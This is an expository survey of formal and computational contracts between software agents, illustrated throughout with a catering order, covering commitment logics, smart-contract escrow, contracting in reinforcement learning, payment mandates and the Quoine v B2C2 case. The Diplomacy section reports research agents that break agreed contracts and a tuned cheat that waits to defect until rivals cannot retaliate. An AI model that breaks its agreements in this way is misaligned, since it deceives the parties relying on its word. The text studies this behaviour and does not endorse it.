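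Specifying when each duty applies also helps. The caterer has a duty to deliver until week 1 ends and a duty to refund afterwards, so the two never apply together. This doesn't work for every clause, though. If the caterer must not use nuts but must label any dish that contains them, both duties apply to the same dish at the same moment.

Guido Governatori's *Representing Business Contracts in RuleML* (2005) uses an operator, ⊗, for obligations that apply when an earlier one is breached. The formula w ⊗ r means that the caterer must deliver in week 1 (w) and that, if it fails, it must pay the refund (r) to make up for the breach. More obligations can be added to the chain, such as a full refund if the caterer doesn't pay the first one.

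This differs from O(w ∨ r), a duty either to deliver in week 1 or to refund. Under that version, a caterer that is late and refunds 120 dollars has not breached the contract, because it has used an option at the agreed price. The caterer pays the same amount under both versions, but the difference matters a great deal to it if another clause lets the manager end the contract after two breaches, or if a marketplace publishes each agent's breaches. Prose contracts can leave unclear which version applies, but parties who write the contract in a formal language have to choose one.

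### Commitments and their life cycle

Researchers who build software agents have mostly worked with commitments. In the notation that Munindar Singh set out in 1999, a commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The antecedent is the condition, and the consequent is what the debtor then owes the creditor. Suppose the catering agents settle on 12 dollars a meal in week 1 with the discount. On Monday the caterer takes on this commitment:

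C(caterer, manager, manager pays 1,200 dollars by Tuesday, caterer delivers 100 meals by Friday)

The parties can change a commitment in several ways.

| Operation | Who performs it | Catering example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The caterer's agent signs the order. |
| Detach | Usually the creditor | The manager pays, so the caterer now owes the meals unconditionally. |
| Discharge | Debtor | The caterer delivers. |
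| Cancel | Debtor | The caterer withdraws because its kitchen has flooded. |
| Release | Creditor | The manager excuses the caterer because the event is off. |
| Delegate | Debtor | The caterer passes the order to another kitchen. |
| Assign | Creditor | The manager gives the right to the meals to another office. |

A commitment detaches when its antecedent becomes true, whoever makes it true. Cancelling usually carries a penalty, which the contract has to set in another commitment. After delegation, the notation alone doesn't determine whether the first caterer is still responsible if the second kitchen fails. Duties often change hands in international trade, so Tan and Thoen, in *Modeling the Dynamics of Transferable Obligations in Business Procedures*, built a formal framework for these transfers that would let electronic messages replace paper trade documents.

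A second commitment covers lateness:

C(caterer, manager, the delivery commitment is violated, caterer refunds 120 dollars within a week)

If the food doesn't come, the two commitments go through these states:

| Event | Delivery commitment | Refund commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The agents sign on Monday | Created | Created |
| The manager pays 1,200 dollars on Tuesday | Detached | Created |
| Friday ends without any food | Violated | Detached |
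| The caterer refunds 120 dollars on the next Monday | Violated | Discharged |

The refund depends explicitly on a violation of the delivery commitment, so the contradiction in the simple logic doesn't arise. If the manager had paid on Wednesday, the delivery commitment would have expired, and the caterer would have owed neither food nor a refund.

The manager might instead promise to pay once the food has arrived. If the caterer waits for the money and she waits for the food, both commitments expire without either party violating one. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), in *Azorus*, describe this kind of deadlock but don't consider it necessarily a fault, since the parties are free not to act. One side may be willing to go first if it trusts the other or if the sum is small.

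### Working out the state of a deal from its messages

Azorus is a programming model for agents that reason about commitments. The programmer writes the commitments in a language called Cupid, and the system turns them into queries over a log of time-stamped messages. The main definitions are simple:

- detached: created, and the antecedent happened in time
- discharged: created, and the consequent happened in time
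- expired: created, but the antecedent didn't happen in time
- violated: detached, but the consequent didn't happen in time

A caterer that delivers before the manager pays has already discharged its commitment, since discharging doesn't require detaching first. The queries can also cover future violations, so the caterer's agent could ask which commitments it will have violated by tomorrow unless it acts, and start cooking in time to meet them.

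Commitments describe what messages mean. In Azorus, a separate information protocol determines which messages an agent may send, by listing each kind of message with the information its sender must already have. In Chopra and colleagues' example, a seller can refund only after a payment, and can't both ship the goods and refund the money. Within those limits the parties can act in almost any order, and an exchange with six kinds of message among a buyer, a seller and a bank can be completed in 658 ways.

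Chopra and colleagues show what goes wrong when a program ignores either the commitments or the protocol. A seller's program that ships whenever it has received payment will also ship when the payment came too late and the commitment has expired. A program that follows the commitments but ignores the protocol may send both the goods and the refund. The manager would want a different protocol from theirs, because if her food is late she expects to get both the food and 120 dollars.

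Repeated orders need separate records. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) explains that each acceptance creates its own instance of a commitment, whose details must stay fixed throughout its life. Otherwise, a refund for a lunch delivered late in March might appear to settle the refund owed for another in April.

Separate logs create a harder problem. *Tosca* (2017) warns that agents may receive messages in incompatible orders and reach different conclusions about which commitments hold. In Azorus, each agent stamps a message with the time it sent or received it. If the manager's payment message leaves at 11:59 p.m. on Tuesday and arrives two minutes later, her agent may record the commitment as detached while the caterer's records it as expired, even though both apply the same precise definition correctly. Chopra and colleagues suggest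 combining Azorus with shared records, or with existing techniques that keep agents' conclusions aligned. A contract could also specify which agent's clock applies.

The software is still young. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) rates a program for verifying protocols as stable, Cupid as beta and Azorus as alpha. Chopra and colleagues evaluated Azorus by reasoning through coding examples, but did not test it with programmers or in real trade. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) continues the work by letting programmers write agents in terms of meaningful actions and hiding more of the details of coordination.

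### Finding what remains to be negotiated

Logic can also help before the parties reach an agreement. *Automated Negotiation from Declarative Contract Descriptions* (Reeves, Wellman and Grosof, 2001) presented ContractBot, a program that starts from a partial contract and derives what the parties still have to settle. The researchers thought a negotiation would be too unstructured to automate if nothing were fixed in advance.

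Some rules in the partial contract, such as how to calculate a payment or what happens if one side fails to perform, carry over unchanged into the final agreement. The others describe the open issues, their options, and how to negotiate them. Potential buyers and sellers add rules about what they are willing to trade. ContractBot then sets up an auction for each combination of options and monitors the results. Each sale becomes a new fact that records the buyer, seller, price and quantity, and these facts complete the contract.

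For the catering order, the fixed part might include the number of meals and the rule for calculating a refund. With three possible delivery weeks and a discount that is either included or not, ContractBot would create six auctions, each to set a price.

The program can check whether a given item has both a willing buyer and a willing seller, and it can compare ways of dividing a deal into parts. Reeves and colleagues tested it on a trading competition in which agents bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment for travellers. With separate goods, it created eight auctions for flights, one for each combination of four days and two directions. It didn't create auctions for complete holiday packages, although several travellers wanted them, because nobody was selling any. When Reeves and colleagues added an imaginary seller and removed the cost of running auctions, it inferred 392 auctions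 for complete packages.

Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that holding a separate auction for each combination becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Bidders also risk buying more than they want. If the manager would accept either week 1 or week 2 and bids in both auctions, she may win both and end up with 200 meals.

### Rules with exceptions

A contract for smooth performance can be short, but the clauses about what happens when something goes wrong take up space. Grosof and Poon (2004), in *SweetDeal*, observe that such provisions make up most of the volume of many contracts. Their system represents them as rules with priorities. In its style, the price of lunch might depend on two rules:

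- normal: the manager owes 1,200 dollars if the caterer delivers 100 meals
- late: the manager owes 1,080 dollars if the caterer delivers 100 meals after week 1

A late delivery satisfies both conditions, so in ordinary logic she would owe two different amounts. SweetDeal lets the drafter add that "late" overrides "normal", so she owes only 1,080 dollars. The agents can negotiate another exception, such as one for missing meals, by adding a rule and its priority, without rewriting the other rules. This suits bargaining because each new offer usually changes only part of the last one.

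A program can run the rules on an imagined delivery before anyone signs, so an agent can calculate what a proposed contract would cost if the food were late. To make the terms less ambiguous, Grosof and Poon connected the rules to formal descriptions of business processes. According to slides by Grosof (2003), the descriptions came from a process handbook compiled at MIT, and SweetDeal grew out of a pilot project on manufacturing supply chains that involved IBM and Boeing. Grosof and Poon's main example is a late delivery in such a chain.

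### Checking every way a contract could go

Some clauses give a party the ability to change the contract, which legal theorists call a power. "If the food is more than a week late, the manager may end the agreement" gives the manager a power, though it is worded like a permission, because it lets her cancel the caterer's duties and her own. *Symboleo* (2020), by Sharifi, Parvizimosaed and colleagues, presents a language in which a contract consists of obligations and powers. The obligations have the same four parts as Singh's commitments, and each obligation, power and contract has defined states that events can change.

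A companion tool, SymboleoPC, translates such a contract into the input of a model checker. This is a program that explores the possible sequences of events and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. The manager might require that whenever she pays, she ends up with either 100 meals or her 1,200 dollars back. If the contract contained only the two commitments in the table above, a model checker would find a counterexample:

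1. The manager pays 1,200 dollars.
2. The caterer never delivers.
3. The caterer refunds 120 dollars.

After that, no commitment is outstanding, and the caterer keeps 1,080 dollars without having cooked anything. A human reader can easily miss this, because "if late" suggests that the food will come eventually. The fix is a third commitment, to deliver by the end of week 2 or refund everything.

Finding such gaps before signing is probably the best reason to write a contract in logic, since people can find them from a log of messages only after something has gone wrong. But a model checker tests only the requirements that somebody states. If nobody requires the meals to arrive before the event, it won't detect that the contract allows them to arrive in the evening.

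### Shared vocabularies and shared rules

Two agents that exchange formal offers must use the same terms. A negotiation ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as party, offer, protocol and object under negotiation, and the relations among them. Tamma and Wooldridge proposed a general ontology so that agents could join different kinds of negotiation without having each protocol hard-coded. A program can use the ontology to check, for example, that a negotiation has at least two participants or that an offer concerns the right kind of object.

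Fernandez and Ito (2017), in *An Ontology to support automated negotiation*, extended this idea and tested it on simulated traffic. Cars approaching a junction voted on which lights should be green. Across 150 simulations, 80% of the vehicles saved time compared with traffic without negotiation, and 6% lost time. These results favour letting cars vote on the lights, but they don't show that the ontology helped, because Fernandez and Ito didn't test cars that voted in the same way using hard-coded messages.

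An ontology defines the terms, but an agent may also need to know the consequences of each deal. *GDL as a unifying domain description language for declarative automated negotiation* (De Jonge and Zhang, 2021) proposed describing negotiations in the Game Description Language (GDL), which researchers had designed for competitions where programs play games they have never seen. A GDL description defines the players, the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, when the game ends and what each ending is worth.

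Given a rule that anyone with a car can carry food, an agent could work out that the manager's staff can collect the meals when the caterer's van is away. It can automatically check whether a move is legal and what an outcome is worth, but finding the best deal may still take a very long search. In ordinary game-playing contests, all players see each other's scores, so the manager would want hers left out of the caterer's copy.

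### Who translates the contract?

Most contracts are in prose, and few managers or lawyers can write Cupid or Symboleo. Wyse and colleagues say that symbolic methods offer rigorous guarantees but often need human experts to translate contracts, which could limit their adoption by agents that work in natural language. In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, Timotheus Kampik of the software company SAP similarly says that companies routinely use software to check whether they are following rules, but that people still have to deal with intelligent exceptions and decide when breaking a rule is justified.

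One way to avoid translation is to start with formal terms. Victor Charpenay argued at the seminar that machines will greatly outnumber people in such systems, so designers should give people better interfaces for using formal languages rather than teach machines to talk in prose. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram expects lawyers to eventually write contracts directly in code. This is reasonable for a standard order, because an expert can write one template for lunches and thousands of managers can fill in the week and the price without seeing any logic. The approach helps much less with an unusual deal or an agreement that already exists in prose.

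The other reply is that language models can do the translating. The evidence is encouraging but limited. Zitouni, Anda and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*, asked models, mainly GPT-4o, to translate English business contracts into Symboleo. They tried 38 combinations of prompt components and checked the results by hand for 16 types of error. The models did surprisingly well for such an obscure language, but still made grammatical errors and misidentified variables. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

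Wyse and colleagues had a model write a structured record of what two players had agreed in a board game, and they judge the record highly accurate. But each entry needed only a square, a giver, a receiver and a colour, far less than a contract with deadlines and remedies. Both players also had to accept the record before it took effect.

A program rejects a translation with grammatical mistakes, but a grammatical translation can still be wrong, which is more dangerous. The caterer in the earlier example promised a discount "if the food is late and cold or incomplete", which has two readings. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, Wolfram expects a translator to offer several alternatives in such a case and a person to choose one. A model that picked a reading without telling anyone would produce a valid formula that one side never meant to sign.

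If the manager can't read the formula, it would be more useful to ask her to approve its consequences. The food can be late or on time, cold or hot, and incomplete or complete, which gives eight combinations. The two readings differ in only two of them, when the food is on time but incomplete. A program can find those two cases and present both sides with the question, "If the food arrives on time but ten meals are missing, does the caterer owe the discount?" One or two such questions would catch many translation errors, if the program has both readings to compare.

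### What counts as edible?

Even a perfect translation into logic leaves some of a contract's words undefined. Suppose the contract requires 100 edible meals, and the caterer delivers lasagne that is safe, lukewarm and slightly burnt. A logic can contain the statement edible(lasagne) and derive that a refund is due if it is false, but somebody has to decide whether it is true. De Vos and colleagues identify this as an obstacle separate from natural language, since policies may refer to information that a computer can't readily characterise.

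The drafter can replace the word with measurable conditions, such as that the food is above 63 °C and left the oven within the last two hours. The parties can then check compliance with a thermometer and a clock, but the caterer could meet both conditions with food that tastes disgusting. The conditions also exclude cold dishes such as salad. Adding more conditions would fix these cases but miss others, for the same reasons that complete contracts are impossible in general.

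Alternatively, the parties can keep the word and agree on a judge, as the family and the travel agency did when they let a language model rate hotels. Wolfram similarly suggests letting a machine-learning system trained on pictures judge whether fruit is "Fancy Grade". The parties can then no longer learn everything the contract requires by reading it, because nobody can readily explain how such a system reaches its decisions.

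The two methods can work together. The contract could treat food below 63 °C as inedible unless the menu lists it as cold, and send any other complaint to a judge who must answer within a day. The logic would then determine what the caterer owes after each possible ruling, and what happens if the judge doesn't answer. This gives the logic a modest role, but the contract doesn't need a full definition of "edible".

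The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for stating what people may do with digital content and data, has permissions, prohibitions and duties much like those of deontic logic. De Vos and colleagues report that it is gaining users although it lacks a formal semantics, which a standards group is still drafting. Until that work is finished, two programs could accept the same licence as valid but give different answers about what it permits.

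## Agreements as programs

A contract written in logic can show that a caterer owes a refund, but somebody still has to pay it. One proposal is to write the agreement as a program that transfers the money automatically, so that neither side has to trust the other to pay, or has to sue if it doesn't. Supporters think this suits software agents, which could read and run the terms they negotiate. Critics answer that the program depends on reports about the outside world, is hard to change once running, and will carry out its terms even when neither side intended the result.

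### Escrow for a lunch order

Developers call such a program a smart contract. Many smart contracts run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so that neither party can stop the program or take the money back. If both parties trusted a bank or a marketplace, it could run the same program on its own machines.

Suppose the agents have again settled on 12 dollars a meal in week 1 with the discount. The manager's agent pays 1,200 dollars into the program, which holds the money in escrow, meaning that neither side can spend it until the program releases it. The program has three rules:

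1. If a delivery signal arrives by Friday of week 1, pay the caterer 1,200 dollars.
2. If the signal arrives in week 2, pay the caterer 1,080 dollars and return 120 to the manager.
3. If no signal has arrived by the end of week 2, return 1,200 dollars to the manager.

Escrow removes the deadlock in which the caterer waits for the money and the manager waits for the food. The caterer can check that the money is in escrow before buying ingredients, and the manager gets the money back if the food doesn't arrive.

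But the program controls only the money it holds. If another client offers 2,000 dollars for lunch on the same Friday, the caterer can accept, give up the manager's 1,200 and leave 100 people without lunch. The agents could also require the caterer to deposit 900 dollars, which would go to the manager under the third rule. Switching clients would then cost the caterer 2,100 dollars, so it would cook for the manager.

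### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied the same idea in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect reward. In their model, several selfish agents act in a shared world, and a contract moves reward between them depending on what happens. Formally, it is a function:

θ: (S × A) ∪ {acc} → ℝᴺ

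S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of combinations of actions the agents can take together, and "acc" is the moment when they all accept the contract. For each of these, θ gives N amounts, one for each agent, which must add up to zero because whatever one agent gains, others pay. While the contract is in force, agent i's reward for the actions a in state s is:

Rᵢ′(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

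One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. Agents who sign can still take any action. The contract changes only the reward they get for each action, so nothing they do counts as a breach in this model.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how a transfer can help. Suppose the manager can either check everybody's dietary needs or skip the chore, and the caterer can either cook carefully or cut corners. With Christoffersen and colleagues' numbers, read as hundreds of dollars, the results are as follows, with the manager's first:

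| | Caterer takes care | Caterer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Manager takes care | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Manager cuts corners | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each side saves 100 dollars by cutting corners, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut corners and lose 200 dollars each, although each would have lost only 100 if neither had cut corners.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who cuts corners pays the other 150 dollars. If both do it, the payments cancel.

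| | Caterer takes care | Caterer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Manager takes care | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Manager cuts corners | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Taking care is now better for each side whatever the other does. Any payment above 100 dollars would have worked, because a party gains 100 dollars by cutting corners. Each side has a reason to sign, because it expects to lose 200 dollars without the contract and 100 with it.

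### When such contracts are guaranteed to work

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for subgame-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its plan, at the start or in any state the game might reach, which rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out. The theorem states that every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward if three conditions hold:

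- Every agent can observe the full state of the world.
- Only one agent, fixed in advance, may propose a contract.
- The available contracts include every transfer up to R_max / (1 − γ).

R_max is the largest reward possible in one step, and γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which agents discount each later step. If R_max is 10 and γ is 0.9, the contract must allow transfers of up to 100, the most an agent could ever collect after discounting. The contract must also identify who deviated from the best joint plan. In general, it needs to record everyone's actions to do this, but if the resulting state always shows who deviated, a much simpler contract based on states alone is enough.

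The theorem concerns the total, not how the agents share it. In the catering dilemma, the party that proposes the contract can add a signing fee of 100 dollars. The other side then loses 200 dollars whether or not it signs, and the proposer loses nothing if it does. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that in equilibrium the proposer keeps the whole gain. Limiting transfers would make the split fairer but might lower the total. Letting both sides propose doesn't solve the problem either, because one of them may choose a contract that strengthens its position for when the other proposes, and the total can then fall below the best possible.

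The experiments used five games with two, four or eight agents. In one, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples. The apples grow only if somebody clears rubbish from a river, but clearing rubbish earns no reward. Under the contract, the other agents jointly paid an agent for each piece of rubbish it removed. In another game, an ambulance that lost 100 points for every step of delay could pay the cars ahead, which lost only 1 point per step, to let it pass.

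Ordinary learning methods found the best contract in the prisoner's dilemma but did badly in the larger versions of Cleanup. Christoffersen and colleagues think the agents were choosing contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Their method, MOCA, first gives the agents random contracts so that they learn what each is worth, then lets them learn which to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents for their joint benefit. The exception was a two-agent game with so many apples that the agents hardly got in each other's way. In a simpler game about investing in a common fund, the controller did better than MOCA.

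Matching the controller is a modest result, because the number of joint actions a controller has to explore grows exponentially with the number of agents, and it may itself have learned poorly. More importantly, Christoffersen and colleagues designed the contracts by hand, so the agents had to agree on only one number. In Cleanup, for example, the design already specified that the agents should pay for clearing rubbish. The simulator also tracked every action and adjusted every reward without error, which an escrow program can't do for an agreement about a lunch.

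### Diplomacy agents that could break their word

In the same year, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tested what happens when nothing enforces a contract (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn, the players can make deals about their next moves, but the rules don't oblige them to keep these deals.

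The researchers took agents that already played without communicating and let them agree on contracts. A contract between players i and j is a pair of sets, D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ contains the moves that i may still make and Rⱼ those that j may still make. The agents negotiated under one of two protocols:

- In Mutual Proposal, each pair of players had only one possible contract, a promise not to attack each other that turn. It took effect if both proposed it.
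- In Propose-Choose, each player could offer every other player a contract that fixed all of both players' next moves. Each then chose one contract from those it had made or received, and two players had a deal only if they chose the same one.

To judge a contract, an agent simulated how the next turn might go under it and estimated each side's chance of winning. It used the Nash bargaining solution to compare deals, with no contract as the fallback. When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated under the Propose-Choose protocol won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, and agents that used the Mutual Proposal protocol won up to 56% more often.

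Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could break their contracts. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep to the contract and chose its best response, whether or not the contract allowed it. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

One defence was to refuse all further deals with anyone who had broken one. This greatly reduced the advantage of cheating, and a stronger defence was to punish the cheat for the rest of the game. The punishing agent chose moves that maximised:

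V(own) − α × V(cheat)

V is a player's estimated chance of winning, and the experiments set α to 1. Suppose one move gives the punisher and the cheat a 30% chance each, while another gives the punisher 25% and the cheat 10%. The first move scores 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 and the second scores 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so the punisher gives up five percentage points of its own chance of winning to lower the cheat's by 20. When most players punished cheats this way, players that broke contracts whenever it seemed useful won less often than players that kept them.

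The researchers also tuned a cheat to play against six punishers. It learned to wait to break a contract until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. Under Mutual Proposal it kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the punishers. In games where it broke a contract, it first did so on average on turn 82, and those games lasted an average of 101 turns.

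Punishment can therefore largely replace enforcement by code, but Diplomacy suits it unusually well. Everyone can see each move, and the contracts define exactly which moves they forbid, so nobody can dispute whether a player has cheated. The players also meet again on the next turn, whereas a client who hires a caterer for a one-off event has no later dealings in which to punish it. Punishing a cheater also sets back the player who does it, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents would have some incentive to stop.

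### Pact and the bookseller

A smart contract specifies what happens to the money, but an agent also has to decide whether to sign it. Pact, the 2026 language whose designers want negotiations to end in a formal object, is meant to include enough information in the program for an agent to make that decision. It builds on choreographic programming, in which a programmer writes the whole exchange between several parties as one program. Software then splits this into a separate program for each party, so that whenever one party sends a message, another is waiting to receive it. As long as the parties run these programs, they can't get stuck waiting for each other.

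Gopinathan and colleagues start with a buyer who sends a bookseller a title. The seller's program looks up a price, and the buyer's program accepts if the price is within a budget. This describes the messages well but treats both parties as machines with fixed responses, although a real seller might raise the price for a keen buyer. Pact therefore adds instructions for choices, values and unknown facts. In words, the new version is:

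1. The world determines the quality of the book.
2. The buyer declares that it values quality.
3. The buyer sends the title.
4. The seller chooses a price and sends it.
5. The buyer chooses whether to accept.
6. If it accepts, the book and the money change hands.

These steps define a game because they specify who chooses what, in what order and with what information. They don't include the parties' true utilities, so each agent privately estimates what the other wants and how good the book is likely to be, then calculates whether to take part. Two agents can therefore interpret the protocol the same way and still disagree about whether it is a good deal.

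Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver, a program that does this calculation. The buyer models a seller choosing a price, that imagined seller models the buyer, and so on down to a chosen depth. With the shallowest reasoning, the buyer takes a high price as strong evidence of a good book, so a seller who expects this charges a high price for any book. With deeper reasoning, the buyer still treats a high price as a sign of quality but gives it less weight. This reproduces part of the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars, where sellers can tell good cars from bad but buyers can't.

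The manager's agent might reason similarly about caterers. Suppose half of them are good, and that good ones quote 12 dollars 80% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time. A caterer who quotes 12 dollars then has an 80% chance of being good. If the poor caterers realise this and start quoting 12 dollars as often as the good ones, the chance falls back to 50%, and the agent learns nothing from the price.

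The solver is a promising demonstration on one small protocol. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet formally defined what Pact programs mean or proved that their translation into games is correct, so an agent that relied on the solver might analyse a slightly different deal from the one it would carry out. Pact also doesn't yet replace escrow. When the original bookseller program is split in two, the seller's half sends the book before receiving the money, so a buyer running different software could keep the book without paying.

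### Signed permission to pay

Payment companies are already using a much narrower machine-readable agreement, which records what a person has allowed an agent to buy. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), these records are called mandates. Each carries a cryptographic signature, so anyone can detect later changes. A checkout mandate starts "open", with the user's goals and limits, and becomes "closed" when the user or the agent approves a particular purchase. A separate payment mandate authorises the payment. An older version of AP2 used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" for roughly the same two stages.

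The manager might sign an open mandate for 100 hot meals by Friday at no more than 12 dollars each. She would sign on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that other parties trust to have obtained her informed consent. When her agent finds a caterer, the caterer checks that the agent has permission to buy these meals, and the payment processor checks that she has authorised payment for this order. The *ap2 mandates* extension to UCP, another shopping protocol, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signed terms. If the caterer later claimed that the price was 13 dollars, the manager could produce a document with both signatures that sets the price at 12 dollars.

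Card companies are building similar systems. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent's live purchase of a cup of coffee, during which Mastercard's system recorded what the customer had authorised. In a separate pilot in Singapore, a business set limits on what its agent could buy and spend. The payment system enforced those limits, so it would have refused a payment that exceeded them even if a seller had persuaded the agent to make it.

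These records are still hard to share. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and payment networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer told an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to look up those instructions. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on an effort to make the three companies' systems work together.

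A mandate proves that the manager gave permission, which is only a small part of an agreement. A 12-dollar limit is easy to enforce, but if she also asked for "something the staff will like", her signature doesn't show that her agent chose well. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a related worry from the security company iProov, that an agent may prove it logged in properly although nobody has verified what its user wanted. At the same conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. If the lasagne arrives cold, the manager will probably have to rely on those rules or the caterer's goodwill, because the mandate doesn't cover cold food.

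### Who reports the delivery?

The escrow program can't detect the delivery itself, so somebody has to send it a signal. If the manager's agent is responsible for the signal, she can accept the lunch, have the agent withhold the signal and get her 1,200 dollars back. If the caterer's agent is responsible, it can report a delivery that never happened. Programmers call an independent service that supplies such facts an oracle. A courier or a sensor at the office door could serve as one, though a sensor might register a box without detecting that it holds only 90 meals.

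Using several oracles helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of three oracles is right 90% of the time, a majority will be right 97.2% of the time. But three services that all copy the courier's website will all be wrong whenever the website is. The oracles must also stand to lose more from a false report than either party could offer as a bribe, which is harder to arrange for high-stakes agreements such as treaties.

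Cheaper drafting doesn't remove this difficulty. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a model by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that separates the cost of writing terms from the cost of proving a breach. In their model, even a tiny cost of writing makes imprecise contracts the best choice. If a contract already has ten grades of performance, an eleventh between "good" and "very good" needs rules to tell it apart from the others, but it improves the outcome in very few cases. The cost of proof doesn't have this effect, because the parties pay it only for what happens.

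Rinehart doubts that AI agents will write more complete contracts, even though they can draft them almost for free. One reason is that a contract is enforceable only if somebody can produce evidence of a breach, and he thinks a court is unlikely to accept an AI system's logs or explanations as proof. Smart contracts also depend on such evidence. An agent could write refund terms for fifty grades of lasagne in a second, but somebody would still have to taste the lasagne to determine its grade.

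The program can work without a ruling on every order. It could pay the caterer a day after the reported delivery unless the manager objects, and send only disputed orders to a judge. The manager would have to put down a small deposit with each objection and would lose it if the judge ruled against her.

### Changing a contract that is already running

Suppose the company moves its event to the Wednesday of week 2 and the caterer is happy to deliver then. With a paper contract, they could agree to the change by telephone. The program would treat Wednesday's delivery as late and send 120 dollars back to the manager, because its rules refer only to dates.

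The agents can plan for this by letting the program accept new terms that both sides have signed. The manager could still refuse to sign and keep the 120 dollars. If either side could change the terms alone, the program would protect neither side. A third-party arbiter could be allowed to amend the terms, but then both sides would have to trust it with the money. They can reduce the risk by limiting the arbiter to the three payments in the original rules, so that a corrupt arbiter could favour one side but couldn't take the money for itself.

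### *Quoine v B2C2*

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about automated cryptocurrency trades, shows how a missing outside fact can lead to a deal that nobody meant to make. Quoine ran an exchange where users traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether, and its own program made about 98% of the standing offers that kept the market active. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped making offers.

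Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out. B2C2, a trading firm, also used a program to set its prices, based on the other offers on the exchange. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had included a default price of 10 bitcoins for one ether so that the program would keep working if it found too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.

On 19 April, the lack of offers led Quoine's system to calculate that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's default price. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price.

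Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had warned elsewhere on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts didn't accept this warning as part of the contract. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake.

The Court of Appeal held that the programs had made valid contracts, although nobody on either side knew about the trades or their terms beforehand. It compared the case to earlier ones about insurance software and a machine that issued parking tickets. Most of the judges also rejected the argument about mistake. Both programs had worked as designed, so the customers weren't mistaken about the price their orders would accept. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which isn't a mistake about a term of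 the contract.

Even if it had been, Quoine would have needed to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake. A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the court considered what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting by mistake would accept the default price, and had set out to profit from that. The judges accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust.

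One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed because any human trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen saw them the next morning, and B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court should be able to undo such trades if both sides recognise the mistake as soon as they see it, nobody else has relied on the trades, and reversing them is easy. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade automatically without reserving any right to review the results.

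The majority's rule makes automated deals more predictable, but it leaves their designers to plan for absurd results. Quoine could have included a right to cancel in its contract with users, or programmed the exchange to reject any price more than ten times the previous day's. The previous day's price would have been a better standard than live prices from other exchanges, which Quoine's program had lost. The caterer's contract needs similar care with its default, because if the delivery sensor fails, the third rule returns the manager's 1,200 dollars even though her staff have eaten the food.

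The decision may not help much with newer agents. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace a trade back to what Boonen had intended. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. If a language model agreed to pay 3,000 dollars for a lunch, its developers would probably never have considered such a deal, and a court would learn little by asking what they knew when they trained it.

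## Agreements in natural language, and tests against coded ones

A program that holds the money for a lunch order can check a date or a payment, but it can't check whether the lasagne is edible. A contract written in prose can at least require edible food. Now that language models can read ordinary contracts, some researchers want agents to use these contracts as people do. Others doubt that agents will understand them in the same way, or keep them. Two studies from 2026 bear on these doubts. ContractSim tested whether agents keep clear contracts that nobody enforces, and CT-Bench compared contracts written in prose with contracts written in code when a program enforced both.

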